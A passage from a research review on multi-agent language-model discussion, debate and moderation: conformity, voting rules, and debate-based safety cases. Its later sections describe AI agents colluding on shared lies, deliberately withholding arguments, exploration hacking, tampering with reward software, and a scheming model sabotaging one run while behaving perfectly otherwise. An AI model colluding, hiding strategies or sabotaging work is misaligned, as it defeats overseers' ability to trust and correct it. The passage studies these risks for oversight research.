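With the example values, $\gamma = 1 \times (1.6 - 1) = 0.6$ and $c^* = 0.6/1.1 \approx 0.55$. If agents withhold 30% of the time, the factor is $1 - 0.15 + 0.42 = 1.27$, and a correct minority of 5% grows to 6.4% and then 8.1%. If they withhold 80% of the time, the factor is $1 - 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.72$, and the same minority shrinks to 3.6% and then 2.6%. The formula ignores a one-round delay before others read a statement. Including it changes the long-run factors to about 1.18 and 0.77 but doesn't change the threshold.

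Internalisation, in which agents adopt answers they stated insincerely, matters as much as silence. Without it ($a = 0$), $c^*$ would be 1, and a correct minority would grow as long as its members sometimes spoke. But if reconsidering is no better than guessing ($r \le 0.5$), the group cannot recover even when everyone speaks freely. Choi and colleagues' tally does not tend towards the truth, so the two theories differ mainly in whether arguments favour the right answer.

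Above $c^*$, a team can still succeed if enough of its members start with the right answer. The threshold exists only when each agent sees at least three others. With a single partner, one correct statement counts as the majority view.

### Testing the model

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on a hidden profile hiring task. Five agents choose between two candidates by counting the positive findings for each, all of which are equally important. The shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also hold one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so they count four against three and choose wrongly. An informed agent holds four private findings for the stronger candidate instead of two, and chooses correctly. The number of informed agents therefore determines the group's initial accuracy.

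In each of three rounds, every agent recommended a candidate and could reveal one finding. The researchers also asked each agent separately for its private answer, promising that nobody else would see it. From these records they estimated $c$, $a$ and $\gamma$ for each AI model and instruction. The gain from discussion fell as the margin $c - c^*$ grew, as the model predicts.

Three other benchmarks gave mixed support:

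- On HiddenBench, gains were large and clearly fell as the margin grew.
- On MedEInst, a set of medical cases in which one crucial finding changes the diagnosis, gains were small but also fell with the margin.
- On MuSiQue, which asks questions that require several linked facts, the relation was unclear. Net correction was negative in every setting, so $c^*$ was zero and the model predicted no recovery. Discussion still brought a small gain. The researchers point out that the free-text format split the wrong answers between many alternatives, and that revealed evidence stayed visible.

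Agents withheld least often when instructed to answer honestly and told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". They withheld most often when told to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and teams told to value cohesion gained the least. The type of task mattered about as much as the instruction. Among the tasks, agents withheld least often on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one option and gives its holder a clear reason to object.

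Switching off step-by-step reasoning increased the gain from discussion in all six models the researchers tested this way, although one model's reasoning could only be set to low. This did not consistently change how often agents withheld evidence, but with reasoning on, they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately and less likely to correct a wrong one. Reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence for the right answer.

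GPT-4o-mini, an older model without built-in reasoning, revealed the decisive evidence more often than the stronger models and gained more from discussion, even though it used the evidence less well. Reasoning could still help teams on tasks where it makes each agent much more accurate before discussion, because turning it off could lose more accuracy than the discussion adds.

To test whether withholding causes the smaller gains, the researchers varied it in four models. When they replaced each agent's public answer with the majority's, the gain almost disappeared. Replacing it with the agent's private answer helped only GPT-4o-mini. In the other three models, public and private answers already matched, so there was little hidden disagreement to reveal.

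That result also points to a weakness in how $c$ is measured. The estimate counts every case in which an agent privately disagreed with the majority in the previous round and then stated the majority's answer, even if new evidence or arguments had persuaded it. In most of these cases involving reasoning models, the visible evidence supported the majority's answer and the agent's private answer had changed to match it. A high $c$ may therefore reflect persuasion by misleading evidence more than concealment.

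The model also underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, because it leaves out the effect of revealed evidence. It ranks settings fairly well, but its threshold does not reliably predict whether a particular team will succeed. Since agents exchanged only recommendations and findings, the experiments don't show how free argument would change the rates.

### Conformity in other experiments

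*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* provides much of the evidence that discussion can do harm. The study tested teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and compared each team's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds of discussion. Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, though several of the drops were small. In the worst case, a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

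Agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent had given it. In Carro and colleagues' panels of copies of one model, minority judges also gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

Promising the agents a reward for correct answers did not reduce these changes and often increased them. An agent that treats the majority's view as evidence can follow it while still trying to answer correctly. Mansuri and colleagues' honesty instruction was more effective, perhaps because it asked for dissent directly.

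Discussion did far better on logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Three agents had to work out every player's role from the players' statements. Each agent first proposed a full solution on its own. The agents then discussed one player at a time, and then voted on each role.

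| Players in the puzzle | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 52.0 points |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 40.7 points |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 32.7 points |

A stronger supervisor model, such as GPT-5, broke ties, which may have helped. But tie-breaking cannot explain most of the improvement, because the agents' individual accuracy also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the smallest puzzles. The experiment doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same amount of computation and the same player-by-player procedure.

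Even here, the majority strongly influenced the agents. Agents in a correct majority ended up right at least 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in only 3.6% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one team. These corrections were rare but contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change, which fits Mansuri and colleagues' emphasis on recovery from a wrong majority.

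The agents' initial accuracy was the best predictor of success, and groups without a clear majority at the start also did better. Letting agents see each other's confidence or discuss everything twice made no significant difference.

### Deciding by vote or by consensus

A group that has discussed a question still needs a rule for choosing its answer. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared voting rules with rules that required agreement from a majority, two-thirds or all of the agents. Each group had three copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert roles. The agents discussed each question before voting, unlike in ordinary majority voting. The table compares the groups' average scores with that of a single agent reasoning step by step.

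| Benchmark | One agent | Discussion, then vote | Discussion until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge questions, where it led by 2.8 points on average, and that voting works better for reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2. Voting's lead came almost entirely from the murder mysteries in MuSR and from SQuAD, which they class as a reasoning task. On StrategyQA the difference was only 0.2 points. They suggest that consensus makes agents check each other's facts, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open.

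The groups differed in discussion length as well as decision rule. Agents could not vote until the third round, so voting groups averaged 3.4 rounds of discussion and consensus groups 1.4. Longer discussion alone probably doesn't explain voting's advantage, since extra rounds slightly lowered accuracy in a separate test on StrategyQA. The recommendation is still tentative because it is based on one small model and only three tasks of each type.

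The agents agreed too readily under both kinds of rule. When they could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of these votes produced no decision. Making each agent write its own first draft raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points. A stricter version, in which agents saw each other's latest solutions but exchanged no other messages, raised it by 7.4 points.

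### Comparisons with simpler methods

Discussion also has to compete with methods that use only one model. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compared five discussion methods with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks one model to reason step by step. They used four models and nine benchmarks. The two most successful discussion methods were significantly better than chain-of-thought prompting in only 5 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and the least successful in none. Self-consistency, a majority vote over several step-by-step answers from one model, performed even better than chain-of-thought prompting.

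The choice of baseline helps explain why earlier studies were more positive. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% when it answered directly, 74.7% with the simplest discussion method, 80.7% with step-by-step reasoning and 82.1% with self-consistency. Compared only with direct answers, discussion would have looked successful. Zhang and colleagues found that some methods corrected many mistakes but also made many correct answers wrong, while more cautious methods changed too few answers to help.

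*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) has the most lopsided result. Five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions. In the simple method, GPT-4o read the five drafts and picked the best. In the alternatives, GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts or scored them against criteria, or five agents held a debate, each defending one draft, before GPT-4o chose. The simple method won 82.5% of the time, the debate 13.8%, the ranking 3.2% and the scoring 0.6%. The debate also used about two and a half times as many tokens as the simple method.

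A "win" meant that GPT-4o preferred the answer. GPT-4o had also picked the simple method's answer, so it was largely judging its own choice. The benchmark has reference answers, but the win rates don't measure how often each method matched them. Kaushal and Singh say they compared each alternative with the simple method separately, but the four win rates add up to about 100%, which suggests a single contest among all four.

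A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 68.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts overall and with 78.1% of those in favour of the simple method. This makes pure self-preference less likely, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so the study doesn't show that discussion produces wrong answers six times as often. Letting a capable model choose among drafts takes little compute, and the study shows that discussion methods should have to beat this baseline.

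Most of the models in these comparisons were small and dated from 2024. Mansuri and colleagues included models from 2026, and their results suggest that better reasoning does not automatically remove the problem.

### Conditions that favour discussion

The case for discussion is clearest when agents hold different information. In hidden profile tasks, where each agent has only some of the relevant facts, a vote cannot combine those facts, however many agents take part. When all agents have read the same material, as in most of the benchmarks above, they can contribute only different reasoning about it.

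Different models can supply such reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had agents switch at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. With the simplest discussion method, the mixed team averaged 76.7% on the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% and 69.9% for teams that used only one of the models. But the mixed team still scored slightly below GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step on its own, which averaged about 77.0%.

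Differences in ability can also hurt. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, a team of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent lost accuracy through discussion on all three tasks, while a team with one agent of each kind gained on two of the three. Wu and colleagues found that diversity helped modestly when the agents were strong but could not make up for weak ones. Pecher (2026) likewise argues in a master's thesis, *Social Reasoning in Machines*, that discussion helps when models have different perspectives and criticise each other.

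Agents also have to voice their disagreement, but assigning them to disagree is an unreliable substitute for real disagreement. In Li and colleagues' experiments, telling one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, because the Gemini agents had already been working well together. Dissent can also be wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that discussion can both expose errors and suppress correct minority views, and that existing methods cannot tell the two cases apart.

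When agents can check an answer, they can more easily recognise that a dissenter is right. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, discussion improved accuracy for six of ten teams on grade-school mathematics, three on general knowledge and none on common-sense questions, which is consistent with this. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, where discussion helped most, agents could test each proposed role against the players' statements. ColMAD outperformed voting with the same amount of computation, also on a task where agents could quote the text they were checking.

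Even when a question is checkable, the agents still have to check the answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* points out that their discussion can quickly settle on the answer of whichever member is right, or of whichever sounds most confident.

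## What happens when a participant is dishonest

Collaborative protocols ask agents to give the judge true information, even when it counts against their own answer. Irving and colleagues designed adversarial debate for agents that might withhold or misstate that information. The experiments in which collaboration beat debate don't test how collaboration works with dishonest agents. Chen and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, only instructed existing models to cooperate and did not train them under a reward, so the agents had nothing to gain by deceiving the judge.

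### The collusion objection

The argument against relying on collaboration has four premises:

1. An agent may mislead the judge if this earns it more reward or serves some other goal.
2. The judge often cannot tell whether a statement is true, so developers can reward only what the judge finds convincing.
3. If one agent's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's lies.
4. If the agents share a reward, an agent that exposes its partner's lie also lowers its own reward, so both may do better by telling the same lie.

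In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly. They warned that because nobody could define honesty in advance, the agents could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but all false.

Invented numbers for the bus lane dispute show how the incentives differ. Suppose A and B both know that the city took the 14-minute measurement during the roadworks. If neither mentions the roadworks, the judge answers yes 80% of the time. If B mentions them, the judge answers no 70% of the time. In a debate, B defends no, so mentioning the roadworks raises its chance of winning from 20% to 70%. Now suppose A and B share a reward whenever the judge accepts their joint answer. They earn it 80% of the time by answering yes and hiding the roadworks, but only 70% of the time by answering no and mentioning them.

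Agents may collude without being instructed to deceive. In *Colosseum* (2026), a coalition inside a larger team gained more when prompted only to maximise its members' combined reward than when its prompt openly encouraged manipulation. The experiment tested prompts, so it doesn't show what training on a shared reward would produce.

Repeated debates don't give debaters more reason to collude. In many repeated games, opponents can profit by trading favours, but in a zero-sum game no deal leaves both better off. The premise that lies will be exposed still requires the opponent to know about the lie, the judge to understand the objection, and the opponent to care about winning. A debater with some other goal could deliberately leave out a winning argument. Irving and colleagues also mention that a very capable agent might tamper with the software so that both debaters win every time. A zero-sum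 reward therefore discourages collusion between agents that want the reward, but doesn't rule it out.

### Replies to the objection

Competing agents also mislead the judge, as critics did in the 2026 training study when they invented quotations. But debate is designed for agents that may mislead, and relies on the opponent to catch them. Pointing out that debate shares the problem doesn't give collaborating agents a reason to expose each other.

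Debate would have an advantage if agents argued less persuasively for claims they don't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They treated an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when they repeated and reworded the question. Four models then debated each other in front of a weaker one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, and Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

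The support is weak, because the judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. The debaters may have done better with their own beliefs simply because the judge, also a language model, tended to share them. When GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for both sides, it rated the ones against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. When the models could choose a side and the prompt described a judge who disagreed with them, they often abandoned their own view. Here too the researchers only prompted the models, but an agent rewarded for a judge's approval would have the same incentive to abandon its view under either protocol.

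Another reply is that agents learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds of training. In the experiment on beliefs, the judge favoured whichever debater spoke last in all but one pairing of models. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might reject a sound argument because it starts from a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. If the judge in the bus dispute dismissed the date as a technicality, B would gain nothing by reporting it. Such errors weaken the case for debate, but they don't make collaboration any safer, because the same judge would also approve a false joint answer from two collaborators.

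Independent verification can answer the objection. A program that checks quotations stops an agent from inventing them, whatever its reward, but not from choosing genuine quotations that mislead. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the liar could not fake a pixel, but it could pick pixels that suited its answer, and it succeeded most often by passing a digit off as an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. An opponent can often supply what a liar leaves out, and quote checking alone does not give a collaborating pair this advantage.

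Developers could also investigate some of the answers afterwards. In the bus example, a joint lie earns 0.8 on average and the truth earns 0.7, if the reward is worth 1. If developers investigate a share $q$ of the answers and impose a penalty $F$ for each wrong one, the truth pays better when

$$0.8 - qF < 0.7, \quad \text{or} \quad qF > 0.1$$

Investigating 5% of answers would be enough if the penalty were more than twice the reward. This works only if investigators can find the right answer, so it helps least on the questions where people most need scalable oversight.

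### Checks that need no opponent

In a debate, the opponent decides what the judge should check. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the two debaters could see. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. If one lied about a pixel's colour, the other could reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden conceded the claim. The researchers found lying extremely difficult in this game. Two agents with a shared reward would have no reason to reveal the pixel that exposes a lie, so somebody else would have to choose it.

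*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person can do this without an opponent's help. In complexity theory, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In the paper's version, a language model defends a fixed claim and a person tests that claim with a series of small checks. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold. The person rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out.

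Their guarantees require the following:

- Each check has a known maximum chance of passing a false claim, however the model answers.
- There is a known limit on how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.
- The person sets the threshold for acceptance before the review starts.
- The person can reach that threshold within the number of rounds available.

Under these conditions, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a limit chosen in advance, even if the model adapts its answers to the conversation. If the model is honest and its claim is true, the chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and that the person checks correctly. Questions that only ask for clarification can help the person choose what to check, but they don't count as evidence.

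Extra checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to be rejected by mistake. In one task that Zhang and colleagues discuss, an organiser can test a conference schedule by checking one requirement at random, such as whether a speaker is free at a given time. In another, a person can test the product of two large matrices (grids of numbers) by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The figures in the table are for a schedule with 20 requirements and one conflict, assuming that each check of a true claim is correct 99% of the time and that nobody passes a false claim by mistake.

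| | Schedule | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a false claim passes one check | 95% | At most 50% |
| Checks needed to bring this below 5% | 59 | 5 |
| Chance that a true claim passes all of them | 55% | 95% |

Random checks are a poor method for this schedule, since the organiser could check all 20 requirements with less work. They are useful when a small check is likely to expose an error anywhere in the answer. For tasks like that, they meet the collusion objection, because the limit on false acceptance doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

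Most disagreements don't have this structure. Nobody knows the chance that a random question about the bus report would reveal the problem with the date. The theory also leaves out statements with no definite truth value, so it doesn't cover the council's question of whether to keep the lane. In the study's simulations, one model questioned another about difficult exam questions, and no people took part. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

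People can also find it hard to check a small step out of context. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their combined verdict was unreliable.

### What a safety case based on debate needs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a sketch of one for a model trained through debate. The model would do AI research for its developer in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it would send back a paper, and the developer would reset the data centre. A collaborative protocol could supply the argument's four parts to different degrees.

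| What the argument needs | How debate would supply it | Could collaboration supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned to play the game well | Training until the rewards level off, with evidence that the model isn't holding back | Partly, but a high shared reward could also come from collusion |
| A model that plays well is nearly always right | A proof about the game's best strategies, plus reliable judges | Only where independent checks or known answers set the reward |
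| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate and retraining on the model's real work | Yes, if the reward favours the truth to begin with |
| The errors that remain cannot add up to serious harm | Restrictions on where and how the model works | Yes, because this doesn't depend on the protocol |

Evidence that the model isn't holding back has to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might avoid a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. UK AISI suggests freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't hiding better strategies. The test would be much less informative if the two models shared a reward, because further training could help the partner find a more convincing lie, which would raise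 both rewards.

The hardest part of UK AISI's sketch is linking good play to correct answers. UK AISI imagines a process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks human judges about all of them. Running it would take far too many resources, but UK AISI assumes that its answers would be true and then tries to show that debate gives nearly the same ones. The main obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find in a realistic amount of time. An honest debater may lose to such an argument even when it knows that a flaw exists.

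UK AISI hopes to avoid this problem with a version called prover-estimator debate, in which one agent breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. It works only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the final answer, and nobody yet knows how often that holds. There is no comparable result for collaboration when an agent may be dishonest. Lechner and colleagues' guarantees for cooperative agents assume that both agents aim for the correct answer.

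Debate also has a collusion problem. Human judges are too slow for training, so the plan uses a model that imitates them, and that model might misrepresent their judgement to help the model being trained. The plan relies on the imitator being too weak to do this, which may stop being true as judge models improve.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes 10 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run containing at least 10 is roughly 1 in 9 million. But a scheming model could behave perfectly in 999 runs and make every action bad in the next, with the same average error rate. The developers would therefore have to keep runs from coordinating. They would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use it only if it passed all of them.

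UK AISI concludes that current techniques don't make the argument in its sketch strong, and the sketch doesn't cover uses in which a few mistakes could be disastrous. Debate's advantage over collaboration is that it offers a reason why a dishonest agent would do worse in training, but that reason depends on assumptions nobody has established.

### Dishonest minorities in groups of agents

Groups of cooperating agents usually don't even have an opponent with a reason to challenge a dishonest participant. *Misalignment Contagion* (Haider and Vosoughi, 2026) examines whether a misaligned minority can shift aligned agents during a deliberation. Mansuri and colleagues cite it as one of several studies in which agents answered differently when assured of privacy.

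Conformity can keep a group in a position that its members would not otherwise choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of agents with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent learned what all the others currently thought and chose an opinion. The agents exchanged no arguments, and the prompt gave them no incentives. The chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

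$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\right\}$$

Here $m$ runs from $-1$, when everyone holds the second opinion, to $+1$, when everyone holds the first. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ measures the model's own preference for the first opinion.

With $\beta = 2$ and a mild preference of $h = 0.1$ for the first opinion, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses that opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, $m$ is $-0.8$ and the chance drops to 6%, so the 10% minority shrinks. With a stronger preference of $h = 0.4$ and the same split, the chance is 17% and the minority grows. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck on the opinion its agents don't prefer.

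A temporary attack can have a lasting effect in that range. In one example, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the added agents. On renewable energy, where the model had a strong preference, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The paper's abstract describes the number of adversarial agents as small, but 35 out of 85 is 41% of the group. The paper also uses "misaligned" narrowly, to mean that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split.

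Much smaller minorities can succeed when agents talk. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. One or three of them kept arguing for the same plausible false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the remaining agents for its answer. The study covered six models and three sets of questions.

| Dishonest agents | Other agents privately giving the false answer at the end |
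|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 44.8% |
| 3 | 60.5% |

On average, about five of the ten agents voted for the false answer when one agent in the group was dishonest, and about seven when three were. Extra honest agents gave little protection. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a single honest agent paired with a dishonest one ended up with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for honest agents in the group of ten on the same questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Knowing the answer beforehand didn't reliably help either. Two of the models knew the same 85% of the facts, but one abandoned 25% of them and the other 80%.

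Most of the damage was not visible in the group discussion. With three dishonest agents, the others privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In a discussion about a painter's birthplace, one agent that had already accepted the false answer in private only remarked to the group on how many members remembered the true one and asked why the sources might differ. This is the reverse of withholding dissent, in which agents repeat the majority's answer while privately disagreeing. A secret ballot would not have rescued these groups, because the agents accepted the false answer more often in private than in public.

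Opinions and public statements don't always separate in this way. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a minority of persistently biased agents also shifted neutral ones, but the neutral agents took on the minority's way of arguing more than its position. Groups can also go wrong without a planted liar. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) shows that small biases in individual models can grow into a biased consensus, and that mixing different agents makes this less likely. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents drifted towards anti-social behaviour over repeated three-player games, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse.

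Honest agents could have limited the damage in the factual discussions by speaking up, but they often didn't. Those that still gave the true answer in private rejected the false one openly in only 61.9% of their turns. Huang and colleagues had not warned them about dishonest members or assigned anyone to check claims, so the results apply to open discussion, not to groups with a critic or a moderator.

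## Moderators that steer a discussion while it runs

A moderator could have asked the quiet agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment what they thought, or sent a doubtful claim back for checking.

### What a moderator does

The role combines several operations, and most systems use only a few of them.

| Operation | What the moderator reads | What it does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
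| Set the agenda | The question and the opening answers | Divides the question into points and orders them | It leaves out the point that matters |
| Choose who speaks | Who has spoken and whose view is missing | Invites a participant to speak | It favours one side or the most talkative members |
| Ask for missing evidence | Claims without support | Asks for a source or an unmentioned fact | Nobody can supply the fact, or only one side has to |
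| Challenge early agreement | How quickly answers converged, and why | Asks how the shared answer could be wrong | It talks the group out of a correct answer |
| Bring talk back to the question | The latest messages and the question | Restates the question or gives feedback | It cuts off a useful digression |
| Summarise | The discussion so far | Restates positions and open disagreements | It drops an objection or gives one proposal extra weight |
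| Stop | How answers change between rounds | Ends the discussion | The answer is stable but wrong |
| Decide | The final answers and reasons | Picks an answer | It overlooks a better answer from the group |

Asking A and B for the date of the 14-minute measurement would achieve little if neither could look it up. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that agents' access to evidence mattered more than the team's organisation. On two benchmarks with questions that require linking several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the share of wrong answers from 74.6% to 36.4%. Adding agents, assigning roles or appointing a supervisor made no significant difference to how often teams failed.

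### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule ends a discussion as soon as everyone agrees. Pitre and colleagues used it in most of their runs, with a limit of five rounds. Groups that agreed in the first round, when the agents had answered separately, were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for groups that needed more rounds. The slower groups probably had harder questions, so the gap doesn't show that discussion did harm, but it suggests that immediate agreement is a fairly good reason to stop.

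Agents that agree later in a discussion may only have copied each other. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict premature consensus, in which agents agree without checking the answer independently. The classifier uses only the agents' answers and stated confidence, and it warns one round ahead. It caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were correct. A simple rule that warned whenever agents disagreed caught 97%, but only 45% of its warnings were correct. That is hardly better than warning every time, since 44% of the discussions had the problem.

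Even a correct warning of premature consensus may be of little use. Pitre and colleagues report premature consensus in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones, but they labelled the two groups differently, and the prompt for failed discussions assumed that something had gone wrong. For the classifier, they used 304 discussions, half of which had reached the right answer, and a labelling model that wasn't given the outcomes. In that set, premature consensus was about as common in discussions that reached the right answer as in those that didn't. A moderator that challenged every early agreement would therefore often challenge a correct answer. The study did not test whether such challenges help.

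The agents' confidence is also a poor reason to stop a discussion. On average, it rose by 10.5 points during discussions that ended in a wrong answer and by only 5.5 during those that ended in a right one.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, stop a discussion when further rounds hardly change the results. Seven copies of a model discussed a set of questions for up to ten rounds. After each round, the researchers counted how many of the seven were right on each question and fitted a smooth distribution to the counts. They then measured the largest gap between its cumulative curve and the previous round's:

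$$D_t = \max_{\psi} \left| F_t(\psi) - F_{t-1}(\psi) \right|$$

Here $\psi$ is the chance that an agent is right, and $F_t(\psi)$ is the estimated share of questions on which that chance is $\psi$ or lower. If $F(0.5)$ rises from 0.30 to 0.33 between rounds and the two rounds' curves are closer everywhere else, $D_t$ is 0.03. The discussion ends when $D_t$ stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

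This rule ended discussions after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with running all ten. But applying it means counting correct answers, which requires an answer key. A designer could use it on test questions to choose the number of rounds in advance, but a moderator could not use it on a question whose answer nobody knows.

Stable answers can also be wrong. On JudgeBench, which tests whether models can tell good responses from bad ones, the answers in most groups were either all correct or all incorrect by the second round. On the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B scored highest with a vote and no discussion, at 81.8%, compared with 73.7% with the stopping rule and 74.0% after ten rounds.

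### Correcting drift

*Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) examined how answers change when agents keep talking. Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B with different expert roles discussed each task for seven rounds, although 99% of groups first agreed within two rounds. On all ten benchmarks, more answers got worse than got better between the first and last rounds. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, 4.7% to 8.7% of answers got worse and 3.7% to 8.1% got better.

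The researchers call this decline problem drift. They score each round's answer from 0 to 1 and add up the changes, so a discussion that moves from a right answer to a wrong one has a drift of $-1$. The definition covers any loss of quality, not only wandering off the subject. Eight experts read 170 drifting discussions and most often found a lack of progress (35%), poor feedback (26%) or a lack of clarity (25%). On writing tasks such as summarising and translating, most discussions drifted at some point, often because the agents kept making small changes to the wording.

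A moderator without an answer key has to guess when a discussion is drifting. Becker and colleagues had a model compare the solutions from consecutive rounds and judge whether the newer one was worse. If it was, either the agents redid the round or a fourth agent gave them feedback on the discussion. The feedback resolved 31% of the drift cases and raised accuracy by up to 3.6% for weaker models. The same model looked for drift and took part in the discussion, so it may have missed the same mistakes as the agents.

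### Supervisors and final decisions

In the standard runs by Pitre and colleagues, the moderator took no part in the discussion. If the agents still disagreed at the end, it read their final answers and explanations and picked one. In other runs, an active supervisor read the responses as they came in, asked follow-up questions, gave guidance and made the final decision when necessary.

With a supervisor, groups switched back and forth between answers less often, but they did not fail significantly less often. On MMLU, teams of three scored 68% with a supervisor and 67% without, and teams of five scored 68% and 62%. On medical questions, teams of three scored 58% with a supervisor and 65% without, and teams of five scored 58% and 63%. Each run covered about 100 questions, so chance could explain differences of this size.

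The study classifies 42.9% of the 3,211 failed discussions it analysed as "moderator or hierarchy failure", a label that covers much more than moderators' mistakes. Its largest subcategory, with 856 discussions, covers groups that did not keep a stable direction. In 348 discussions, the supervision was weak or the moderator asked the wrong questions. The final step produced a wrong answer despite better information from the agents in only 219, about 7% of the failed discussions.

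### Training or removing the moderator

A prompt may not be enough to make a model a good moderator. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the latest responses from two agents, then either asks for another round, up to a limit of five, or stops the discussion and gives the final answer.

Training rewards the moderator for using the correct format, for choosing correctly between stopping and continuing, and for giving the right answer if it stops. The correct choice is to stop if at least one agent has already given the right answer and to continue if neither has.

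Suppose each part of the reward is worth one point and one of the agents is right. Stopping with the right answer earns 3 points, stopping with the wrong answer earns 2, and continuing earns 1. The training therefore teaches the moderator to end the discussion once an agent has the right answer, even if the moderator might choose the wrong one.

The researchers kept the agents the same and changed only who or what ended the discussion and chose the answer. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

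| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
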